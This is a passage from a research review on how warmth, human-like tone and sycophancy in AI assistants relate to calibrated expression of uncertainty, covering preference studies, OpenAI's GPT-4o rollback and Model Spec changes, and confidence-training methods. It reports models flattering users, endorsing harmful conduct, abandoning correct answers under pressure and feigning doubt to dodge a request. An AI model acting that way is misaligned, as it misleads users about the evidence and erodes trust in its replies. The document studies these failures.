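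Memory for the facts of the emergency, such as how many people were inside, did depend on the combination of chatbot style and reliability information. With the human-like chatbot, people who were told nothing about its reliability scored 5.6 out of 7 on questions about the video. Those given the 75% figure scored 5.0, and those who also saw the colours scored 4.8. Reliability information made no significant difference with the machine-like chatbot. Kellij and Kerstholt had not predicted this pattern and want to see it replicated. The human-like replies were wordier, which may have left people less attention for judging how certain each part was.

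## Do users want human-sounding assistants, and how have developers responded?

Cheng and colleagues found that preferred replies scored as less human-like on average than rejected ones in all five datasets they analyzed with their HumT metric. The preferred replies also scored as less warm and more socially distant. Developers who give an assistant a friendly, human-like manner usually assume that people want one. The analysis covered more than 400,000 examples, with preferences recorded between replies to the same prompt. Two of the datasets, Chatbot Arena (14,000 internet addresses) and PRISM (1,500 participants in 75 countries), come from people using chatbots.

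The differences are small. PRISM has the largest, with an average score of 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones. (The paper gives the two numbers in the opposite order, which contradicts its own conclusion.) Since HumT is a logarithm, the gap corresponds to a ratio of

$$\frac{e^{0.08}}{e^{0.04}}=e^{0.04}\approx 1.04$$

so GPT-2's odds that a person rather than a thing was speaking were about 4% higher for the rejected replies.

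Tone may not explain even this difference, because the two replies in a pair often came from different models, and the paper's examples suggest that the chattier reply was often simply worse. When a user asked how to make some code asynchronous, Llama 13B began "No problem, I can help you with that!" while an early Claude model went straight to the methods. When asked its age, a model called Dolly replied that it was 30. UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, consists of ratings by an AI model, so it is at best indirect evidence about users.

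Users' preference for less human-like replies varied little across topics. In the Chatbot Arena data, it held within every topic, although replies about life advice and creative writing were more human-like than replies about coding. Greetings were an exception in PRISM, where the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, but this difference was not statistically significant. Race, gender, age and familiarity with language models did not explain people's preferences.

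### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human, using a method they call DumT. They took pairs of replies from PRISM, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, and kept only those in which the preferred reply *c* had a lower HumT score than the rejected reply *r*. They then trained Llama 3 8B on 500 of these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

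$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{\pi_0(c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(r\mid x)}{\pi_0(r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply to prompt *x*, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the original. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than it was originally. HumT affects the loss only by determining which pairs the model learns from, so the model can also pick up any other difference between the two replies.

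As a control, the researchers trained a second copy on 500 pairs chosen at random, regardless of HumT. On 3,565 test prompts, the DumT model sounded less human than both the control and the original Llama. The control also sounded less human than the original, so training on ordinary preference data already has some of this effect.

On RewardBench, the DumT model did better than the original and about as well as the control. Its gains on some parts of the test are weak evidence of ability. In one set of maths problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could do well just by disfavouring "I". The DumT model did worse on the part covering ordinary chat, where the answer key often ranks replies such as "Sure, I can help with that!" above direct ones. That part makes up a quarter of the overall score, so developers have a reason to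 keep the pleasantries whether or not users like them.

The researchers then asked people to compare replies from the DumT model and the original Llama on 500 prompts where their tone clearly differed. Three people judged each pair. The majority preferred the DumT reply for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference well within chance. The comments suggest that the split was nearly even because some people want a friendly assistant and others a plain one, rather than because people hardly care about tone. Some annotators liked the original for being "personable" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly". Those who preferred DumT called it "less wordy" and "more to the point", and some objected to an AI that apologised or pretended to care ("I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry").

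This training could also remove expressions of doubt. In one printed training example, the rejected reply includes "I'm not sure I fully understand your request." In another, a Claude model's reply declining to take a side on transgender women in sport is rejected in favor of one that starts by describing the debate. Selecting pairs this way could add to raters' existing bias against hedges. The researchers evaluated tone, RewardBench scores and people's preferences, so their results do not show whether the DumT model hedged less, or whether it dropped hedges that readers needed.

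### People prefer advice that takes their side

A later study by Cheng, Jurafsky and others, published in *Science* in March 2026, seems to point the other way. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the researchers first asked 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for advice about conflicts with other people. They used existing collections of advice questions and 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the forum agreed that they had. Across both sets, the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. On a third set, describing harmful acts such as deceit and lawbreaking, they endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time.

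More than 2,400 participants then discussed conflicts with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. Some used dilemmas from the forum, and others recalled conflicts of their own. Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more likely to want to use the model that gave them again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. An exploratory analysis in the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

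The two sets of results are compatible because flattery and human-likeness are different traits. Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to skip a friend's wedding. "The decision reflects a reasonable ordering of priorities" flatters the user but sounds like a report. "Honestly, I think you hurt her, and I'd call her tonight" sounds like a person and doesn't flatter. A user could dislike chatty pleasantries and still enjoy being told they were right.

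Much of the flattery in the *Science* study was formal. The models tended to use neutral, academic language and rarely wrote that the user was "right". One user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply is impersonal and hedged with "seem", but the hedge expresses no doubt about whether the user behaved well. The neutral language may be why participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective.

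Flattery of this kind is also a calibration problem. A model given only one side of a quarrel has little basis for judging it, and if its reply omits the other person's view, the user doesn't see the main reason for doubt. Participants became more sure of themselves without learning anything new about the dispute.

The study also shows why developers can't rely on preference as a measure of benefit. Participants favoured the model that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and they didn't notice its bias. Likewise, the slight preference for plainer replies in the earlier results doesn't prove that such replies serve people better.

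### ChatGPT's changes of personality

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and withdrew it within about a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it wanted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective", and that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says it gave too much weight to this short-term feedback, and the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises a later post-mortem, in which the company concluded that it should test for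 personality problems as it tests for safety risks.

When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users had the opposite complaint, that it was cold. OpenAI has adjusted the tone repeatedly since then. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and, for October 2026, on the copy of those notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Date | Model | Change |
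|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better support for people in distress, in "supportive and grounding" language |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational default personality |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More "measured and grounded" tone |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
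| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 | More concise, with less flattery |

These changes have not consistently made assistants warmer. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January 2026 and more restrained less than three weeks later, and its latest change reduces flattery. By January 2026, users could also choose a base style and tone for ChatGPT and separately adjust its warmth and use of emojis.

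The January note is headed "Personality System Prompt Update", which suggests that OpenAI changed the default personality with instructions rather than further training. This may matter for accuracy, because in the *Nature* experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, prompting models to be warm reduced accuracy less consistently than training them to be warm. But that experiment used other models and a different prompt, so it can't show how ChatGPT's warmth setting affects accuracy.

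The update of 3 March bears most directly on calibration. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Instant is more accurate, which would justify some loss of caution, and that it uses fewer caveats and fewer overly declarative phrases. Removing caveats can make a model more or less informative, depending on which ones go. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and hedge 20 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, leaving 8 errors unhedged. If an update removed 16 of those hedges, all from right answers, there would still be 8 unhedged errors, and three quarters of the remaining hedges would mark a mistake. If it instead removed half the hedges from each group, the number of unhedged errors would rise to 14, though users would probably find both versions equally smooth.

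Users, like the raters in preference training, can't easily tell these two versions apart. OpenAI nevertheless writes that the March update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that problems in these areas don't always show up in benchmarks. User feedback shows reasonably well which caveats annoy people, but it is a poor guide to whether the caveats were needed.

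OpenAI made similar changes to speech in June 2025, when it gave ChatGPT's voice subtler intonation and a more realistic cadence, including pauses and emphases. The release note describes the pauses as a way to sound more fluid and human-like, and does not link them to the model's confidence.

### Written rules about honesty and tone

OpenAI publishes its intended behaviour for its models in a document called the Model Spec, which sorts instructions into levels of authority. Users have to ask explicitly to override a user-level rule. A guideline is a weaker default that the model can drop when the context implies that the user would want it to.

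The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gave expressing uncertainty a fairly low rank. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules against lying and sycophancy were user-level, but the rule about expressing uncertainty was only a guideline. The model could therefore, in principle, drop its hedges for a user who seemed to want brisk answers, even if the user never asked it to. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described the default style as warm, empathetic, helpful and adaptable.

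OpenAI has since revised the document several times. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

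*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the revised values, in which honesty and transparency now include being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules, and the model is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can explicitly ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

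The current rules thus let a model infer which tone a user prefers, but not which conclusion. Expressed confidence is harder to classify, because a hedge is both a matter of style and a claim about the evidence. If a user has always liked short, direct replies, the model can drop "Great question!" under the style rule. If it also drops "probably", it makes a stronger claim than its evidence supports, which conflicts with honesty. The sensible reading is that the model should keep the doubt and express it briefly. A model trained on users' reactions could easily learn to cut both phrases.

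OpenAI has also changed how its Model Spec treats warmth. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found that OpenAI had removed "kindness" and whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that these were never matters of style. The spec still includes care as a value, but Newsroom America's summary describes it as attention to people's circumstances, respect for social and professional norms, and reliable work, all of which a model could provide in a plain voice.

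The new Spec leaves much about tact to judgement. One passage that Mowshowitz quotes criticises models that optimise "for immediate approval", as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. It also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. The example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but the user decides. The model should therefore neither agree silently nor override the user, but how bluntly it should warn them is left open. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

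Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and that the October revision widened the gap. If he is right, each approach has a weakness. Ranked rules make it easier to check whether honesty should take priority in a given case, but only if the developer foresaw the case and ranked the rule correctly, and OpenAI at first ranked expressions of doubt low. An appeal to character can cover cases that nobody foresaw, such as how to tell a grieving user that a comforting belief is doubtful, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a reply has violated the standard.

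Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The study tested 16 models from six developers against written specifications and found gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current Spec.

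### Do developers measure calibration for each personality?

Users who can choose between a warm and a plain assistant would benefit from knowing whether the two are equally reliable, but public reports on models contain little information about this. The reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked had no calibration results. OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave rates of wrong and declined answers for each model as a whole, without separating them by personality.

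A single figure for a model can also cover several versions of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's safety and abilities), distinguishes the July and August releases of GPT-5.6 Sol because both remained in use in different products. The less flattering GPT-6 of October 2026 went to people using ChatGPT without signing in, on the free plan or on the cheaper Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they reach their message limit, and their main GPT-6 model did not change. Two people who both use "GPT-6" may therefore be talking to models with different conversational styles, even if neither has changed the personality settings.

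The measurement itself would not be difficult. A developer could ask the same factual questions under each setting and count how often the model gives a wrong answer without a hedge. If that happens on a share *p* of *n* questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two settings is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 questions and a rate of about 10%, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, and using the same questions for both settings would usually narrow it. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the average rise in errors Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. The developer should also report how often the model declines to answer in each setting, since a personality could reduce confident errors by making the model answer fewer questions.

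## Can a model be trained to sound natural and still show how sure it is?

Some of the remedies described so far make an assistant's confidence less misleading without teaching the model to express it. For example, correcting a reward model removes a penalty on hedging, and presenting an answer as the user's own gives the developer a better confidence score. Other researchers have trained models to express their confidence, first as percentages and later in ordinary words. They report much more about calibration than about whether people like the replies.

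### Why squared error rewards candour

Suppose an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, and the model states a confidence of *q*. If the answer is right, the squared error is (1 − *q*)². If it is wrong, the squared error is *q*². The expected error is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the last term by stating a different confidence. The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the expected error is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property, such as the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

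If *p* is 0.6, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Stating either 95% or 25% raises it to 0.1225 + 0.24 = 0.3625, because both are 35 percentage points from *p*, so underconfidence adds the same penalty as overconfidence of the same size.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence. The second correction by Leng and colleagues has the same flaw.

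A proper scoring rule doesn't by itself reward good answers. If a model gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported 0% confidence, its squared error would be zero, while an honest attempt with a calibrated confidence of 60% would average 0.24. A training method therefore needs a separate way to encourage good answers.

### Teaching a model to state a percentage

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error to the number a model writes after its answer. The model answers a question and then begins a line with "Confidence:". At that point the researchers read the probability *w*ᵢ that it assigns to each whole number *i* from 0 to 100. They check whether the answer was right, set *y* to 1 or 0, and compute

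$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model puts a probability of 0.8 on writing "90" and 0.2 on writing "50". The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. Training reduces this loss by moving probability towards lower numbers. After a right answer, training moves probability towards higher numbers. On questions where the model is right 60% of the time, these adjustments balance at "60".

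Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when all the weight is on the confidence score closest to the true chance that the answer is right. This is because the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for all possible scores, and that score has the lowest loss. The method needs only a record of which answers were right, not examples of correct confidence scores.

The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that usually requires several steps of reasoning. Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other sets, covering maths, trivia, common misconceptions and questions that need a strategy. These are the averages over all five:

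| Model | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUC, before | AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUC means that the models did more than lower their confidence on every answer. But Qwen was still badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.42 on HotpotQA itself. The proof describes the best possible result of training, and a short run on a real model may end far from it.

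Llama's accuracy also fell modestly on all five question sets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. The other two models became less accurate on some sets and more accurate on others.

The researchers also asked the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in words, which it had not practised. It produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken." GPT-4o judged how sure each reply sounded. By that measure, the calibration error was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the untrained Llama given the same instruction, and the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.62. Training with percentages therefore also improved the confidence the model expressed in words, but the improvement was smaller than for percentages, partly because the untrained model's words were already better calibrated than its percentages.

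Li and colleagues did not measure whether people found these replies fluent, helpful or pleasant. Their paper's only hint about fluency is that training on the confidence score alone apparently made Llama sometimes omit its confidence or repeat itself. They therefore added an ordinary text-prediction loss to keep its output close to normal.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the squared error into reinforcement learning. Their model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a numerical confidence. The reward combines a point for a right answer with a Brier penalty on the confidence. If the two parts have equal weight, the expected reward for a model that states its true chance is

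$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The expected score for honest confidence rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right. At *p* = 0.6, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating 95% scores 0.2375. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence now scores zero.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, made calibration worse. Their combined reward substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, both on the kind of questions used in training and on others. Training with this reward also worked better than training a separate classifier to assign confidence scores afterwards. This suggests that much of the overconfidence produced by reinforcement learning comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.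 The paper's main results cover accuracy and calibration, not fluency or user preference.

Both methods add a well-calibrated confidence score to a reply but don't change its wording, so a paragraph that sounds certain can still end with "Confidence: 60%". Ghafouri and colleagues found that how certain a model sounds often doesn't match the score it gives.

### Scoring an answer by what readers conclude from it

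A long answer contains many claims, and a single percentage can't cover them all. So in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues judge an answer by the forecasts that readers make after reading it. Suppose a model writes a short biography, and a reader uses it to forecast the person's birth year. "She was born in 1961" might lead the reader to give 1961 a probability of 95%, while "She was born around 1961, I think" might lead to 50%. The model's answers are linguistically calibrated if forecasts like these come true as often as the readers expect.

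Collecting human forecasts throughout training would be expensive, so the researchers trained the model with cheap substitutes for readers and then tested it on real people. People made better-calibrated forecasts from its answers than from those of strong models trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. The benefit carried over to scientific questions. The model had not been trained to write biographies, but in a simulated evaluation, claims throughout its biographies were calibrated.

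Unlike the percentage methods, this approach trains on perceived confidence. Anything in the text that changes a reader's forecast affects the score, whether it is a hedge, a long explanation or a friendly opening. In principle, a warm tone would lose points only where it misled someone, but this depends on the substitute readers reacting to tone as people do. The paper's main claims are about forecasts, not about whether people enjoyed reading the answers or found them natural.

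### Rewriting answers with matched hedges

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and edit its answers. Their best-performing procedure works as follows:

1. Sample 20 answers to the question, group them by meaning, and take one answer from the largest group.
2. Use the share of answers in that group as an estimate of internal confidence.
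3. Correct the estimate with a formula fitted to questions with known answers.
4. Look up five hedges that readers take to mean roughly the corrected confidence.
5. Have another model rewrite the answer using those hedges as a guide.

The correction in the third step takes an average confidence μ and returns

$$\mu'=\sigma\bigl(w\,\mathrm{logit}(\mu)+b\bigr)$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, σ turns the result back into a probability, and *w* and *b* are the two fitted numbers. If *w* were 0.5 and *b* were −0.5, a confidence of 0.90 would become about 0.65, and 0.60 would become about 0.43.

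The lookup table records the average reading of each hedge and how much readings vary. Two hedges can have the same average even when people agree on what one means and disagree about the other. The procedure picks hedges that match the corrected confidence in both average and spread.

Yeh and colleagues tested five open models and found that the rewrites cut calibration error by 50% on MMLU, 45% on TruthfulQA and 59% on a set of reading-comprehension questions. Telling a model to hedge reduced the error much less. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, the error was 0.43 for ordinary answers, 0.39 when the model was told to hedge, and 0.25 after the rewrites.

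Part of this gain is a general drop in confidence. The correction formula keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as *w* is positive, so any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones has to come from the confidence estimate. With agreement among samples as the estimate, the AUC of the wording rose from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. Estimating confidence from how sure the original answer sounded still cut calibration error by 38% to 43%, but AUC hardly changed, so the rewrites sounded less sure without giving readers a better idea of which answers to doubt.

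The readers in these tests were also simulated. The same three small language models rated the hedges for the lookup table and then rated how sure the rewritten answers sounded, so the rewrites were bound to match the target fairly well. The models' ratings correlated at about 0.85 with human ratings on a separate collection of statements, which makes them a reasonable substitute, but human ratings of the rewrites would probably match the target less closely.

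In the rewriting prompt, the researchers asked for a response that "sounds natural and fluent". They checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning, but not whether the rewrites were natural or fluent, or whether anyone preferred them.

### Metacognitive feedback

The methods so far try to match a model's expressed confidence to the truth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly try to match it to the model's internal confidence, which is called faithful expression. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and the researchers propose that a model will improve more easily if it can predict how well it is doing.

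The researchers first teach a model to follow each sentence with a confidence value between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes several replies to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score depends mostly on faithfulness, and less on correctness, calibration and format. The researchers estimate internal confidence from repeated samples, as Liu and Cohan did.

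The new element is a second question to the model: in what share of its sentences is the stated confidence close to the internal one? The researchers compare this prediction with the actual share and compute

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

For a reply with above-average faithfulness, they multiply the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + *Z*. Suppose three of a reply's four sentences state a confidence within 0.1 of the model's internal confidence, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicts a share of 0.75, *Z* is 1 and that part of the signal doubles. If it predicts 0.25, *Z* is 0.75 and that part is multiplied by 1.75. Less faithful replies get no bonus, so the model can't gain by being unfaithful and predicting it correctly.

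In a final stage, a separate model turns the numbers into words. It receives the reply, up to 20 suitable hedges for each sentence, and details of the audience and style. It then edits the text to read smoothly. A developer can change the style in this stage without repeating the training.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. The scores below are averages on a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1:

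| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Metacognitive feedback | After conversion to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Much larger models scored lower, even with a prompt designed to improve their faithfulness (0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% in Llama and from 55% to 57% in Qwen. The match between internal confidence and correctness also improved in both models, although in Llama ordinary reinforcement learning improved it more (a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.26).

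Converting the numbers to words lost almost nothing. It also did not require a stronger rewriting model, since Qwen3 8B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

This is the only paper in the group whose main results include human ratings of naturalness and helpfulness. Three graduate students who work with language models compared replies on 120 examples and agreed closely with one another. The new method's replies had a win rate of 98% for naturalness and 95% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win.

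The replies used for comparison were easy to beat, however. They came from the fine-tuning method of Eikema and colleagues, which relies on fixed sentence templates. Asked who produced the film *Compliance*, a model trained that way wrote "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." Almost anyone would find this less natural than the new method's reply, which named a producer and added "though I'm not very confident in this answer."

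A test of whether calibration makes a model sound less natural would compare its hedged replies with the same model's original, unhedged ones. Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Yeh and colleagues did not make that comparison. The ratings show that one way of expressing doubt can sound much better than another, but not whether users would rather see no doubt expressed at all, as the preference data behind reward models suggest.

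The variety that makes these replies sound natural goes against the advice of Ulmer and colleagues to keep to one phrase for each level of confidence. A method that draws on 20 different hedges for each level avoids repetition but may give users less chance to learn what the model means by each one.

### Staying firm without turning cold

Well-calibrated hedges won't help much if a friendly assistant abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Developers could remove the friendliness, as the DumT training partly did, or match the tone to the request, as Shi and colleagues did with adaptive fine-tuning. An easier option is to instruct the model to put accuracy first.

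Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested that instruction on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies. Another model played the user, following a plan but reacting to the assistant's replies, and a third model judged the transcript.

The researchers scored sycophancy separately from failures of what they call "calibrated validation". Sycophancy includes giving in to pressure, flattering the user and treating weak evidence as proof. Calibrated validation means acknowledging what a user feels, accurately and in proportion, and leaving personal decisions to them. The term is unrelated to probabilities.

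Their running example is a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and asks for help with a complaint. A reply that calls the delay deliberate, with no evidence of intent, is sycophantic. A reply fails on validation if it corrects the complaint but ignores the user's obvious frustration, or if it describes the user as "traumatized". A good reply could acknowledge the frustration and still point out that a missed deadline isn't evidence of motive.

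With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to test for sycophancy. Of these failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, by 24 to 57 percentage points. The rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

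The same prompt made replies colder. Failures of validation rose in all eight models across the 110 conversations where some acknowledgement was warranted. The rise was statistically significant in these five:

| Model | Validation failures, ordinary prompt | Validation failures, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
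| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

With the accuracy prompt, about half of the validation failures were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild. Measuring only sycophancy would have made the prompt look like a clear success.

The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone, which could explain some of the coldness, so Pulipaka and colleagues tried other wordings on 200 of the conversations. A three-sentence prompt about accuracy still increased validation failures in three of four models, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth increased them in two. Asking for accuracy therefore seems to make at least some models colder.

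The researchers wrote a third prompt that kept the rules about holding a position but asked for proportionate warmth and attention to what the user had disclosed. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models, with no more than two validation failures per model in 110 conversations. Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 24.9% of conversations and GPT-6 Astra in 8.2%. The plain accuracy prompt still produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy, so some trade-off remained, but most of the coldness was avoidable. The researchers tuned the third prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, and they present it as an example of what prompting can achieve, not as an independent test.

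The failure rates come from deliberately difficult conversations. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. The differences between prompts are more informative than the rates themselves, because the researchers tested every prompt on the same scenarios.

One of the sycophancy rules comes close to requiring calibration, since it asks a model to weigh the evidence on both sides by similar standards and match its confidence to the strength of that evidence. Under the ordinary prompt, the models broke this rule in an average of 18% of the sycophancy conversations. But a judge who finds a reply too sure hasn't measured how often such replies are right, so a model could pass every test in FIGS and still be badly calibrated on factual questions.

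### Warm replies to difficult users

Prompts can be fragile, so some researchers have tried to teach models firmness during warmth training. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) suspect that warm models become too compliant because of their training conversations. In most friendly conversations, the user is pleasant and the assistant does what the user asks, so a model learns warmth and compliance together.

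To separate the two, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 ShareGPT conversations. It made the users less agreeable, so that they were sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure. It made the assistant's replies warm but calming, like those of someone trained to de-escalate arguments. For comparison, the researchers made a second set using Ibrahim and colleagues' method, which rewrites only the replies. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on each set.

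Ordinary warmth training made two of the four models comply more often with a set of 300 harmful requests. After training on the difficult users and calm replies, all four complied less often than before any training and still scored as warmer than their starting versions on a metric like SocioT. Rewriting only the users kept most of the safety benefit, but warmth fell in two models and rose only slightly in the others. The warmth therefore seems to have come from the calm replies.

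In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, however, the new training increased warmth only about half as much as ordinary warmth training did (0.017 against 0.030 in Llama). Some of the safety advantage may come from the models being less warm. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage over ordinary warmth training on the 300 requests was statistically significant only for Llama. The new training also lowered MMLU scores in all four models, by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

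Refusing a harmful request is different from correcting a mistaken user, and Cheung and Yang did not measure sycophancy or calibration. Their idea could still apply to both, since a user who keeps insisting on a false date puts similar pressure on a warm model. But one of their examples suggests a risk. When asked for instructions on torturing someone, the newly trained model apologised, wrote that it was "not quite sure what you mean", and offered to help if the user explained further. The researchers present this as a warm refusal, although the request was clear and the model avoided it by expressing unfounded doubt. If a model learned to disagree with users in the same way, its hedges would become less informative as it became more polite.
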